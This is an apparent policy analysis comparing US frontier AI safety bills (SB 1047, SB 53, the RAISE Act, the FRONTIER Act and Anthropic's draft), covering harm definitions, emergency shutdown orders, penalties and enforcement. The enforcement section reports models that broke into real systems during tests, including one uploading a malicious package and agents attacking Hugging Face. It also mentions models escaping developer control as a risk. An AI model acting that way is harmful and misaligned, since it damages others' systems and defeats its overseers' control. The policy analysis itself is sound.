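| FRONTIER Act | Catastrophic risk | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53, except that it covers any help that isn't publicly available and adds cyber weapons |

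SB 1047 defined a critical harm as an outcome, and the developer's duties concerned the risk of that outcome. SB 53 instead defines a catastrophic risk, which is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to the listed deaths, injuries or damage. The law does not specify how probable such a risk must be, so one court might consider a 1 in 1,000 chance of a pandemic material while another dismissed it as remote. New York's amended law uses the same definition, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

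SB 1047's last category, for other harms of comparable severity, allowed for dangers that the drafters hadn't foreseen, though it made the bill's reach less predictable. The lists of harms in the later bills have no such catch-all. If a model running a chemical plant made a mistake that killed 200 people, without helping anyone make a weapon, doing anything that would count as murder or assault, or evading human control, SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act probably wouldn't cover the accident, while SB 1047 might have.

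### What the definitions leave out

All these bills exclude some harm from information that people could find elsewhere, but they compare the model with different sources. The final text of SB 1047 excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get from something other than a covered model, so a model below the compute threshold could count as a public source. Under SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act, the information must be available in "substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model, so a developer can't excuse its model by pointing to a rival's chatbot, whatever its size. This avoids the moving baseline that weakened SB 1047's earlier test for hazardous capabilities.

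The words "substantially similar form" matter because models are good at combining scattered facts. If the steps for making a toxin are spread over 40 scientific papers and a model turns them into one clear protocol, the developer can show that every fact was public but would have more trouble showing that the protocol was. The exclusion also applies only to information, so it doesn't cover harm a model causes by carrying out an attack itself with well-known techniques.

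Unlike SB 1047, the later measures don't count a fall in share prices as damage. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists this exclusion among the exemptions that legislators added to SB 53 in 2025, and the FRONTIER Act includes it in the definition of property. Without the exclusion, a cyberattack that took 0.1 percent off the value of a trillion-dollar company would reach the $1 billion threshold. Share prices also partly reflect the repair bills and lost sales that investors expect, so counting both would count some of the damage twice.

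The bill also excludes harm caused by a model combined with other software if the model doesn't materially contribute to that harm. If a criminal gang does $2 billion of damage with its own malware and uses a model only to translate the ransom note, the model has contributed almost nothing. If the model had found the security flaw that the malware exploited, its contribution would clearly be material. Courts would have to decide the cases in between, such as a model that wrote a fifth of the code.

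SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act also exclude lawful activity of the federal government, which would presumably cover an authorised military cyber operation.

### A $600 million cyberattack

Suppose a model with no meaningful human oversight attacks a regional electricity company and does $600 million of damage, but nobody is hurt. SB 1047 would have counted this as a critical harm. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act don't count damage on that scale as catastrophic. Changing the facts changes the results:

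| Attack on the electricity company | SB 1047 | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model acts alone and does $600 million of damage | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| The company's shares also lose $700 million in value | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| The model acts alone and does $1.2 billion of damage | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| A hacker directs every step, using attack code the model wrote, and does $1.2 billion of damage | Probably covered | Probably not covered | Covered if the code is a cyber weapon and such help isn't publicly available |
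| The model acts alone in three separate attacks, each doing $400 million of damage | Covered as a series | Probably not covered | Probably not covered |

SB 53, California's current law, differs most from the federal bill in how it treats hacking. It covers a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, so it leaves out attacks that a person closely directs. That is a serious gap, because criminals can do great damage with a model they supervise.

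The single-incident rule also excludes harm that is large only when many incidents are added together. If criminals used a model for 10,000 ransomware attacks costing $200,000 each, the damage would total $2 billion. Neither text defines an incident, so a developer could argue that these were 10,000 incidents, though a regulator might call them one campaign.

The $600 million attack could still matter under the newer measures, because they cover risk as well as past damage. If the attack cost $600 million only because engineers restored the power in two days instead of four, the same model may pose a foreseeable risk of doing over $1 billion of damage next time. A regulator could argue that the risk existed before any such attack happened.

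SB 1047's $500 million threshold was to rise each year with California's consumer prices. The $1 billion threshold in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act is fixed, so at 3 percent inflation it would be worth about $744 million in today's money after ten years.

### Publication, shutdown and bans on release

SB 53 does not expressly give any official the power to take a dangerous model off the market. A large developer must publish how it reviews risk assessments when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively internally. It must also comply with its own safety framework, so if the framework promises to withhold models above a certain risk level, releasing one would break the law. But the developer chooses whether to make that promise and can later remove it if it publishes its reasons. California's legislators wrote in the bill's findings that safety "will depend in part on frontier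 developers taking due care", and the New York State Senate included nearly the same sentence in the amended RAISE Act.

SB 1047 went further by requiring a developer, before training a covered model, to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training and every copy or derivative of the model under its control. The developer's safety and security protocol had to describe when it would do so. The developer also had to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure, for instance if a power company relied on the model.

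The shutdown duty covered only models the developer controlled, so it did not require a remote off switch in every downloaded copy, as some open-source developers had feared. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection told them that their downloads would not contain "an immutable kill switch". This limit protected open-weight releases, but it also meant that a shutdown could not stop a dangerous model once other people had copied it.

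The bill similarly required companies that rent out large computing clusters to be able to shut down the machines a customer was using to train or run a model. This applied to clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. A cluster at that minimum, running at 40 percent of its capacity, would take about 29 days to perform 10^26 operations.

The second measure banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, or using it for anything beyond training, reasonable evaluation and legal compliance. No official had to approve a release, so the developer would have judged the risk first, and the Attorney General could then have asked a court for an injunction.

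In the June 2024 version, a court could also order a full shutdown or the deletion of the model's weights, but only after harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The final text dropped deletion. It allowed injunctions without requiring harm or an imminent threat, so the Attorney General could have sued over the risk alone.

It was hard to decide which risks were unreasonable because the bill didn't define the word. It listed factors for judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care, including how its protocol compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models. If every leading company had taken the same risk, that comparison would have helped all of them, although no factor was conclusive under the bill.

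New York briefly adopted a similar ban. Under the RAISE Act as passed in June 2025, a large developer could not deploy a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Before Governor Hochul signed that version, lawmakers had agreed to make changes she wanted, according to A&O Shearman. The March 2026 amendments removed the ban. None of the three state laws now prohibits releasing a frontier model on the grounds that it is too dangerous.

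### How a federal emergency order would work

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A narrow order could block anonymous customers from using the model's hacking abilities while leaving everything else available. By default, an order also covers fine-tuned versions of the model and any later model trained in substantial part on its outputs.

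The procedure has two stages. Suppose the Secretary serves a provisional order on a developer on 1 March:

1. The Secretary needs only a preliminary determination that the risk is imminent. She normally gives the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but she can skip this if there is no time.
2. The developer has until 11 March to ask for a hearing. If it asks on the last day, the Secretary must decide by 10 April. At the hearing, she has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
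3. The provisional order lapses on 15 April at the latest, after 45 days. To keep the restrictions in place, the Secretary must issue a final order before then, with a written finding.
4. A final order issued on 15 April lapses on 14 July, after 90 days. The Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, but each renewal requires a new finding based on the facts at that point.

The Secretary must end an order early if the developer meets the conditions stated in it or the danger has passed. She can't issue a second provisional order on essentially the same facts, and she has three days to send Congress a copy of each order.

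The courts have a limited role. A developer generally can't challenge a provisional order until the Secretary has issued a final one, unless it argues that the power itself is unconstitutional. The federal district court in Washington can then overturn the final order only if it is arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. A judge who disagrees with the Secretary must still uphold a reasonable decision. The order stays in force during the case unless the court suspends it.

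The word "imminent" may also be a weaker limit than it seems. The U.S. House of Representatives text defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk". A risk can be present today even if the attack might be a year away. On a literal reading, the Secretary could suspend almost any model that already poses a foreseeable and material risk of catastrophe. A developer would object that this reading makes "imminent" meaningless, and a court might agree.

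Under the bill, no one in the federal government, including the President, could restrict a frontier developer's model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk except through this procedure. An official who gave a different reason, such as a threat to military supply chains, could still try to use another law.

### The dispute over Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. To suspend a model under the draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court that there was a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage. The risk would also have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). No other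 agency or official could suspend a model.

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who can suspend a model | The Secretary of Commerce | A federal court, if Commerce asks |
| When a court normally considers the case | After a final order | Before any suspension |
| How much weight the government's judgement carries | A court upholds it if it is reasonable and lawful | The court decides every question "without deference" |

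AI safety advocates thought the draft bill would make a dangerous model too hard to stop. Hashim (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that Commerce would have to make its own detailed case, separate from anything an independent evaluator had found. The court would also have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public, but Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft didn't tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

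Calvin also argued that the draft would probably make it harder to get a court order against a frontier model. Unlike the FRONTIER Act, it would have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Hashim did find improvements on the federal bill, including stronger provisions on company security and ways of handling containment failures and automated AI research.

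凤凰网 added that no publicly disclosed AI incident had reached the draft's threshold. The bar is high, but the power to stop a model could still be useful because it is meant to prevent harm worse than any so far. The harder problem would be proving that such harm was imminent.

*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a statement defending the draft by Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team. He said the power to halt a model is substantial and "should be guarded against abuse", so courts should apply a meaningful standard. He wanted courts to act quickly in an emergency, as they can over dangerous workplaces or chemicals, and agreed that the bar must not be so high that nobody ever uses the power. He said the harm thresholds came directly from California law, but that it was probably time to reconsider them.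 Anthropic also promised to revise the provisions that override state law.

Mowshowitz replied that workplace accidents are ordinary dangers, while a mistake with frontier AI could be irreversible, so the government should be able to take a model down first and argue about it afterwards. He also noted that workplace safety law lets the Secretary of Labor ask a court for a temporary order without notifying the employer.

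That example suggests that a judge can be involved without a dangerous delay. The more serious obstacle in Anthropic's draft is what the government must prove. A judge who gives no weight to the views of officials or evaluators would have to decide from scratch whether, say, a model's virology skills create an imminent danger. The evidence on such questions is often uncertain, as Anthropic's own biology tests show, and under the draft the model would probably keep running in those cases.

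Anthropic had reason to fear abuse because the Pentagon had designated it a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military uses of its models. Hashim saw the draft as the company's attempt to protect itself from a "capricious executive branch". But stricter rules for catastrophic-risk orders wouldn't necessarily have prevented that designation, because the government gave a different reason for it. Cimino himself said the draft would leave the government's other national security powers in place.

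The FRONTIER Act's emergency power is also open to abuse. A Secretary who wanted a favour from a company could threaten to suspend its main model just before a product launch. A 45-day loss of all sales would cost a company with $40 billion in annual sales about $5 billion, so the threat alone might be enough. The hearing wouldn't offer much protection, because the Secretary would review her own order or choose the officer who did. She would have to give reasons and notify Congress, but for up to 45 days the company normally couldn't ask a court to stop her.

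Suspending a model immediately and holding a court hearing within a few days would reduce both dangers. Mowshowitz, who also takes the possibility of abuse seriously, favours a formal power to suspend models, provided companies can quickly challenge its use in court. The FRONTIER Act allows immediate suspension but delays the court challenge, while Anthropic's draft requires a court case before a model can be suspended.

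### Approval before release, and outright bans

Other federal bills avoid the need to prove an imminent danger by requiring developers to act before release. Under the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, the Department of Energy would run a testing programme for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over material such as code, training data and weights. They could not deploy a model unless they complied.

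The bill doesn't set a safety standard that a model must pass, so a developer that cooperated fully might still be free to release a model with alarming results. In practice, the department could delay a release by asking for more information. Senator Schiff's newer MONITOR Act requires government approval.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, is the most restrictive of these bills. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. The government would have to show that a model had a prohibited ability, but not that it was about to cause a catastrophe, so the bill's reach would depend heavily on which traits count as precursors. The magazine Reason argued in November that the bill would criminalise AI that already exists. Casar has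 since prioritised a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

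## What are the penalties, and have they been used?

By 5 December 2026, no authority had publicly announced a fine under any frontier AI safety law. The laws are new. California's SB 53 is the only American one whose main duties already apply, and the European Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until August.

### What each measure provides

| Measure | Maximum civil penalty | Who can seek or impose it |
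|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, final text | 10 percent of the model's training compute cost, then 30 percent for later violations; only after harm or an imminent risk | California's Attorney General |
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | California's Attorney General |
| RAISE Act as passed | $10 million, then $30 million | New York's Attorney General |
| RAISE Act as amended | $1 million, then $3 million | New York's Attorney General |
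| Illinois SB 315 | $1 million, then $3 million | Illinois's Attorney General |
| FRONTIER Act | $1 million per violation per day | The federal Attorney General and participating state ones |
| EU AI Act | 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission |

SB 1047 would have tied the penalty to the cost of the model. In June 2024, that cost included all development spending except labour, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024). The final text of *SB 1047*, from the California Legislature, counted only the computing used for training, at average cloud prices. For a developer that spent $1 billion on that computing and $200 million on data, the change would have cut the maximum first penalty from $120 million to $100 million.

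The August amendments also changed when the Attorney General could act. The June version allowed the Attorney General to seek a penalty for any violation, but a court order only after harm or an imminent threat. The final text allowed court orders without that condition, but limited penalties to violations that caused injury, property damage or theft, or that posed "an imminent risk or threat to public safety". If a developer had skipped its promised tests and nothing had gone wrong, the Attorney General could have asked a judge to order the tests, but probably couldn't have sought a penalty.

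Calvin wrote that the limit on penalties was a response to worries about premature enforcement. He added that California courts grant injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury, a bar he called "high but reachable". A developer whose only violation was filing a document late would therefore probably have faced no sanction.

Under the amended SB 1047, the Attorney General could still have tried to block a dangerous release, and could have sought damages and large penalties after an accident. *California SB 1047 Watchdog or Lapdog*, published in Tech Policy Press, therefore goes too far in arguing that the amendments effectively erased the bill's enforcement mechanisms. But the article is right that a careless developer with no accidents would have had little to fear.

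SB 53's penalties changed in a less obvious way. The September 2025 analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists a cut in the maximum from $10 million to $1 million among the concessions to opponents. The $10 million maximum had applied only to repeat violations of the worst kind. Under the July amendments described by the same Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the penalty depended on what the developer knew and how much danger it created:

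| Violation | July 2025 maximum | Final maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Unknowing, no serious danger | $10,000, with 30 days to correct a first violation | $1 million |
| Knowing without serious danger, or unknowing with it | $100,000 | $1 million |
| Knowing, with serious danger | $1 million, then $10 million | $1 million |

The final law lowered the maximum penalty only for repeat offenders who knowingly created serious danger, and raised it for everyone in the milder categories. It also dropped the 30-day period for corrections. A late report is unlikely to cost near $1 million, because *California § 22757.15* (2025) makes the amount depend on the severity of the violation.

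New York cut its penalties much further. The RAISE Act as passed, reproduced in the New York Legislature's *New York § 1422*, allowed penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The amended law, in the New York Legislature's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427*, allows $1 million and $3 million. The Illinois General Assembly chose the same amounts as the amended law and added a penalty for failing to hire an auditor.

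The main penalty sections of all three state laws apply only to *large* frontier developers. Smaller frontier developers must also publish transparency reports, report serious incidents and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk, but those sections set no fine for breaching these duties. A company with a powerful model and little revenue may therefore face no specific penalty for ignoring even its lighter duties, though an attorney general might be able to use a general business law instead.

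The federal bill has harsher penalties for continuing violations. The summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan lists maximum penalties of $1 million per violation per day, and $10 million per violation per day for disobeying an emergency order to suspend or restrict a model. Willfully disobeying such an order would also be a crime. New York and Illinois also have a daily penalty, but it is only $1,000 and applies to large developers that fail to file their disclosure statements, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* (2026) and the Illinois text.

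### Who can sue

Only the Attorney General can seek the penalty under SB 53, so a customer or advocacy group can't sue for it even if a newspaper reveals that a developer skipped its safety tests. Illinois also gives its Attorney General exclusive power to seek the main penalties and states that the act creates no private right of action. According to PYMNTS, the RAISE Act as passed had no private right of action either. If the attorney general lacks the staff, expertise or political will to bring a case, nobody else can bring it.

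The FRONTIER Act would reduce this dependence on one office. The federal Attorney General could sue, and so could any state attorney general who opted in to receive developers' reports. If California opted in, for example, it could sue a developer that was on good terms with the federal administration.

Whistleblowers can sue over retaliation under SB 53, but Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025) notes that they can win only injunctions and attorneys' fees. A safety researcher dismissed for reporting a violation might get her job back, but she would need another law to recover damages. SB 53 protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Legislators removed contractors from its protections shortly before the bill passed.

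People harmed by a model can still sue under ordinary law. The Illinois act expressly preserves existing rights and remedies, as SB 1047 would have done. A hospital that lost patients in an AI-assisted cyberattack could sue the developer for negligence and might use the developer's broken safety promise as evidence, but it would still have to prove that the developer's carelessness contributed to the attack. According to PYMNTS, the first version of New York's bill made a developer responsible for harm from a person's misuse of its model only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in the harm, the misuse was reasonably foreseeable, and a different design or better security could have prevented the harm.

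The European Commission can fine a company directly, and the company may then challenge the fine in court. An American attorney general has to win a civil case before a company can be fined.

### The same breach under every measure

Suppose a developer has an annual turnover of $20 billion and has spent $1 billion on computing for its latest model. In its framework, the developer promises to test the model's hacking ability weekly while employees use it internally. The team falls behind and runs no tests for 60 days. Nobody is hurt, and the developer has never broken the law before.

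The result depends heavily on whether the breach counts as one violation or as 60. The FRONTIER Act counts each day as a separate violation. The state laws don't say how to count a continuing violation, so the table shows both readings. The daily reading treats every day after the first as a "subsequent" violation where that raises the maximum.

| Measure | One violation | 60 daily violations |
|---|---|---|
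| SB 1047, no harm or imminent risk | $0 | $0 |
| SB 1047, with harm or imminent risk | $100 million | $17.8 billion |
| SB 53 | $1 million | $60 million |
| RAISE Act as passed | $10 million | $1.78 billion |
| RAISE Act as amended, Illinois SB 315 | $1 million | $178 million |
| FRONTIER Act | Not applicable | $60 million |
| EU AI Act | $600 million | $600 million |

Courts would be unlikely to accept the largest figures in the right-hand column, because a penalty of $17.8 billion would be almost 18 times what the model cost to train, and a "subsequent" violation more naturally means one that follows an earlier finding or warning. For the state laws, the left-hand column is the safer guide. A prosecutor could increase those penalties by finding other violations in the same events. For example, if the company had also falsely told the public that it was following its framework, that statement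 would be a separate violation of SB 53, for a total of $2 million.

The Future of Privacy Forum suggests that a daily penalty may be more lenient than the state laws. It reads the earlier Great American AI Act draft as capping the penalty for a continuing violation at $1 million a day, while the state laws don't clearly prevent a court from counting several violations on one day. That is possible, but in this example the state would have to persuade a court to count separate violations, while the federal total would follow directly from the bill.

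In December 2026, SB 53 is the only American law in the table that could apply, because New York's law takes effect in January 2027 and Illinois doesn't require a framework until 2028.

The European figure of $600 million is the highest in the left-hand column, but it is a maximum, and a first breach that hurt nobody would probably bring a far smaller fine. A developer that breaks its own framework doesn't automatically infringe the AI Act. The Commission would have to show that the developer had failed in one of its duties under the Act, such as assessing and reducing systemic risk.

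If the company had defied a federal emergency order for the same 60 days, the maximum penalty under the FRONTIER Act would also be $600 million. The breach would have to continue under a final order, because a provisional order lapses after 45 days.

### Would these penalties deter a large developer?

For a company with $20 billion in annual turnover, the $60 million federal penalty equals about 26 hours of revenue, SB 1047's $100 million penalty equals just under two days, and the European maximum equals 11 days.

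A purely financial calculation would compare the expected penalty with what the company gains by breaking the rule. The penalty deters the company if:

probability of having to pay × penalty > gain from the breach

Suppose skipping the tests frees enough staff and computing to launch a product early, for an extra $20 million in profit. A 1 in 30 chance of paying a $600 million penalty would cancel that gain. The chance would have to be 1 in 5 for a $100 million penalty and 1 in 3 for a $60 million penalty. A $1 million penalty would not cancel the gain even if the state caught every violation. More audits and better protection for whistleblowers make violations more likely to be discovered, but they can't make up for a maximum penalty lower than the profit.

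This calculation leaves out most of what a real company would worry about. A company publicly found to have broken its safety promises could lose customers, government contracts or investors' confidence, and the finding would help anyone suing it for negligence. If customers pay partly for the company's reputation for safety, these losses could be much larger than the fine. They are less predictable, though, and a company with few competitors may hardly notice them. So the low state penalties may still have some effect, mainly by producing an official finding that others can act on.

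A fixed maximum fine also takes the largest share of revenue from the smallest companies it covers. For a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.2 percent, 40 times the share that the $20 billion company would pay. A maximum set as a percentage of revenue avoids this. The European rule also has an alternative maximum of €15 million, so the fine can be substantial even for a laboratory with almost no revenue.

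SB 1047 instead set penalties as a percentage of training cost, so the maximum would have been higher for larger models. At the bill's $100 million minimum, the maximum first penalty would have been $10 million. The penalty for a given model would have fallen with the price of computing. But the bill had useful protections against evasion. It would have voided contracts that shifted the developer's liability to customers, and let courts make affiliates pay if the group had arranged its companies to avoid liability.

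### Do the penalties encourage vague promises?

In the example, the company broke the law because it had promised *weekly* tests. A competitor that had promised to test "as appropriate" could have skipped testing for the same 60 days and argued that it had kept its word. Fining companies for breaking their own rules therefore gives them a reason to write rules that are hard to break. A higher penalty strengthens that reason, so raising SB 53's maximum without changing anything else could make frameworks vaguer.

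A company can also weaken a precise rule before breaking it, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons. If the company in the example had decided at the start that monthly tests were enough, it could have rewritten its promise, which would have exposed it to criticism but probably not to a fine. The penalty therefore works much better against companies that forget or ignore their rules than against those that openly relax them.

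SB 53 penalises failure to publish a "compliant" document. A compliant framework has to describe the developer's approach to a list of subjects, including how it defines and assesses thresholds for dangerous abilities. If a framework said only that the company takes safety seriously, the Attorney General could argue that it doesn't describe an approach. But a few general paragraphs on each subject might well be enough, because the law sets no standard for how good the approach must be.

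Legislators have considered better remedies. The July 2025 version of SB 53 would have required auditors to report any place where a safety protocol was too unclear to tell whether the developer had complied, but legislators removed this duty along with the rest of the audit requirement. SB 1047 would have made the quality of a developer's protocol relevant to whether the developer had taken reasonable care, so a vague protocol could have counted against the company in court. The FRONTIER Act's minimum requirements for frameworks, which the Under Secretary would have 180 days to write, could also help. If they included a minimum frequency for testing, no large developer could comply just by promising to test "as appropriate".

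In the best-known complaint under SB 53, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI in February 2026 of releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required for models with high cyber capability, Fortune reported that month. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous but said it was confident that it had complied with the law. If a court found both readings reasonable, the state would struggle to prove a violation, even though OpenAI wrote the ambiguous wording.

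### Enforcement up to December 2026

California's Attorney General has not publicly brought a case under SB 53 over that complaint or any other. The office may be investigating confidentially, since prosecutors often don't announce an investigation until they sue or settle.

The public also cannot tell how many incidents developers have reported, because SB 53 exempts these reports from public-records requests. California's Office of Emergency Services is due to produce its first summary on 1 January 2027, and the Attorney General must publish a similar one on whistleblower reports from the same date. Both will be anonymised and aggregated, so they may show how many reports arrived but not which companies sent them. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1422* will also exempt New York's reports from disclosure.

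The clearest case for enforcement arose in the summer of 2026, when several companies' models broke into real computer systems during tests. Anthropic disclosed four such incidents between 30 July and 9 September. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged that the models had recklessly discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, but found no attempt at concealment. CNN and The Indian Express reported that Meta and Google had confirmed their models also entered real companies' systems during tests. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face.

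SB 53 is poorly suited to incidents like these because its reporting rules are narrow. None of the accounts mentions a death or injury, and Anthropic found no concealment in its four cases, so on the published facts Anthropic probably had no duty to report them to California. The Attorney General could still seek a penalty if a company had promised in its framework to isolate its test systems and failed to do so. Whether one configuration mistake breaks such a promise would again depend on the wording.

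The European Commission may act first. It plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as December, according to a Reuters account of a Bloomberg report on 4 December. It had already asked both companies how they contain and test their models, The Next Web reported in October. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers such tests. That argument seems weaker if customers could already use the model involved. The companies may also dispute whether the Commission can fine them for anything that happened before 2 August, when it gained that power.

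The most active federal enforcer in the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), is using consumer protection law, which is much older than the AI safety bills. In October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of that law, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. According to Axios, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives later that month and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

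The FTC is relying on its general power over unfair or deceptive business practices, which has no compute or revenue threshold. If a company advertised safeguards it didn't have, the FTC could call the advertisement deceptive without proving catastrophic risk. But it generally can't fine a company for a first violation of the general ban on such practices. It usually has to obtain an order against the company, and can seek civil penalties if the company then breaks the order.

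## Why did SB 1047 fail and SB 53 pass?

Both bills passed the California legislature easily. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024 and signed SB 53 exactly a year later. The reasons he gave for the veto explain little of what changed between the two decisions.

### From introduction to veto

Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice sponsored it. In California, a bill's sponsors can be outside groups that promote it. The Senate passed the bill 32 to 1, with seven abstentions. In late August the Assembly's first count was 41 to 9, with at least two Republicans in favour, according to The American Prospect.

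Opposition to SB 1047 came at first from trade associations. The June 2024 committee analysis from the California Legislature lists 19 organisations that opposed the bill outright, including CalChamber, TechNet, the Chamber of Progress, and associations of land title companies and fuel retailers. The campaign grew over the summer. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz launched a website claiming that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI development", as Transformer reported. Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up investor Y Combinator both hired lobbyists with connections to Newsom. On 15 August eight California Democrats in Congress asked him to veto the bill, and the former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi came out against it the next day.

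The Prospect calculated that three of the eight, Zoe Lofgren, Anna Eshoo and Ro Khanna, had received $4.2 million over their careers from AI and software companies, AI investors and their employees. That doesn't show the money decided their position, since all three represented parts of Silicon Valley, where many constituents work in the industry.

The bill's supporters included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the union SEIU California and, at the last minute, Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI.

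### Would it have ended open-weight release?

The *CA SB 1047 AI bill coalition letter* (2024) predicted a "gradual legislated phasing out of open-source AI near today's frontier". Lofgren's letter of 7 August, published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024), gave two reasons to expect this. Developers would be liable when other people misused their models, so they would stop publishing them. They would also have to build in kill switches, but no entrepreneur would base a product on a model that its developer could turn off at any time.

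The kill-switch argument was out of date when she made it. Since June, the shutdown duty had left out copies beyond the developer's control.

Her point about liability was better, and the Assembly's privacy committee had partly conceded it. The original developer remained responsible for a published model until someone fine-tuned it with at least 3 × 10^25 operations. OpenAI had said that its models' behaviour begins to change after 50 to 100 training examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens. By the formula given earlier, fine-tuning a model with a trillion active parameters on that much text takes about 1.2 × 10^18 operations. The developer therefore remained responsible for such a model even after others had fine-tuned it with up to 25 million times the computation needed to start changing its behaviour. The committee wrote that it was "not clear" that any developer could guarantee a model's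 safety over that range.

The August amendments required reasonable care instead of assurance, which made the duty easier to meet but didn't remove it. Anyone can strip the safeguards from published weights, so a careful developer would have had to check whether the model was safe without them. The developer could publish if tests showed that it was, but if the tests were inconclusive, as Anthropic's biology tests were for Claude Opus 4 in 2025, a company lawyer would probably have advised against publishing.

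SB 1047 would have discouraged open-weight release only for models that might be dangerous, which was part of its purpose. It would not have affected any well-known open-weight model of the time. Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, was trained with about 38 percent of the compute needed to reach the bill's threshold.

Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) added that developers could publish such models from another state and Californians could still download them. This understates the bill's reach, since it applied to any developer doing business in California, wherever it trained or published the model. But a foreign laboratory that did no business there could have ignored the bill, and Californians could have downloaded its weights just as easily.

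### Would it have burdened start-ups?

The objection that SB 1047 would cover small companies was fair until June 2024. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis describes a performance test in the March text that could have covered a small company with an unusually efficient method. The $100 million cost test then excluded such companies, and a later $10 million minimum for fine-tuning protected those that adapt other people's models.

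After that, the bill could cover a start-up only if it spent sums that few start-ups have. Anthropic (2024), which expected to be covered, wrote to Newsom that the compliance burden looked "feasible" and that the bill largely exempted smaller companies.

Opponents also argued that the bill would hurt small companies indirectly. Many of them build on models that large companies publish for free, and they would suffer if the large companies stopped. That is true, but this argument is only as strong as the open-weight argument that the bill would lead large companies to stop publishing their models.

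Lofgren and Eshoo also worried that if only a few large companies had to comply, those companies would gain influence over the regulator and use it to protect their position. They wanted a way for small firms to meet the same requirements safely. Any narrow law carries the risk of such influence, but extending the requirements to small firms would have created the burden that other opponents objected to.

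### Uses, misuse and foresight

CalChamber objected that the bill regulated "AI technology as opposed to its high-risk applications". Regulating specific uses makes sense for software that screens job applicants, because the employer is easy to identify and can test the tool for bias. It works badly for weapons, because someone planning an attack won't register as a high-risk user, and once a model's weights are public, its developer can no longer refuse to help.

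Lofgren and Eshoo suggested controlling the physical tools that weapons require. This would help against biological attacks, which need equipment and materials, and there is no reason not to regulate AI models as well. Physical controls would do little against cyberattacks.

Y Combinator argued that developers can't predict every use of a model. It wrote in a letter that responsibility for misuse "should rest with those who abuse these tools" (quoted in Geek News Central's *Little Tech Brings a Big Flex to Sacramento*, 2024). Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024) compared a model to a word processor, whose maker can't promise that nobody will use it to type a ransom note.

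A ransom note would have fallen far short of SB 1047's definition of critical harm, though. Developers would have had to consider only a short list of catastrophes, and they can test whether a model helps with a pathogen without knowing who might ask. Courts can already hold a company partly responsible for harm it should have foreseen. Anthropic saw it as a benefit that the bill would clarify this liability and tie it to the quality of the company's safety protocol.

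The comparison fitted the bill's text better as it stood on 8 August, when the three organisations wrote. That version would have required developers to name test results that gave "reasonable assurance" about versions of the model that other people might make, and the organisations asked legislators to define the phrase. A week later, an amendment replaced that standard with reasonable care, which courts have long applied.

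### Too speculative, or too late to wait?

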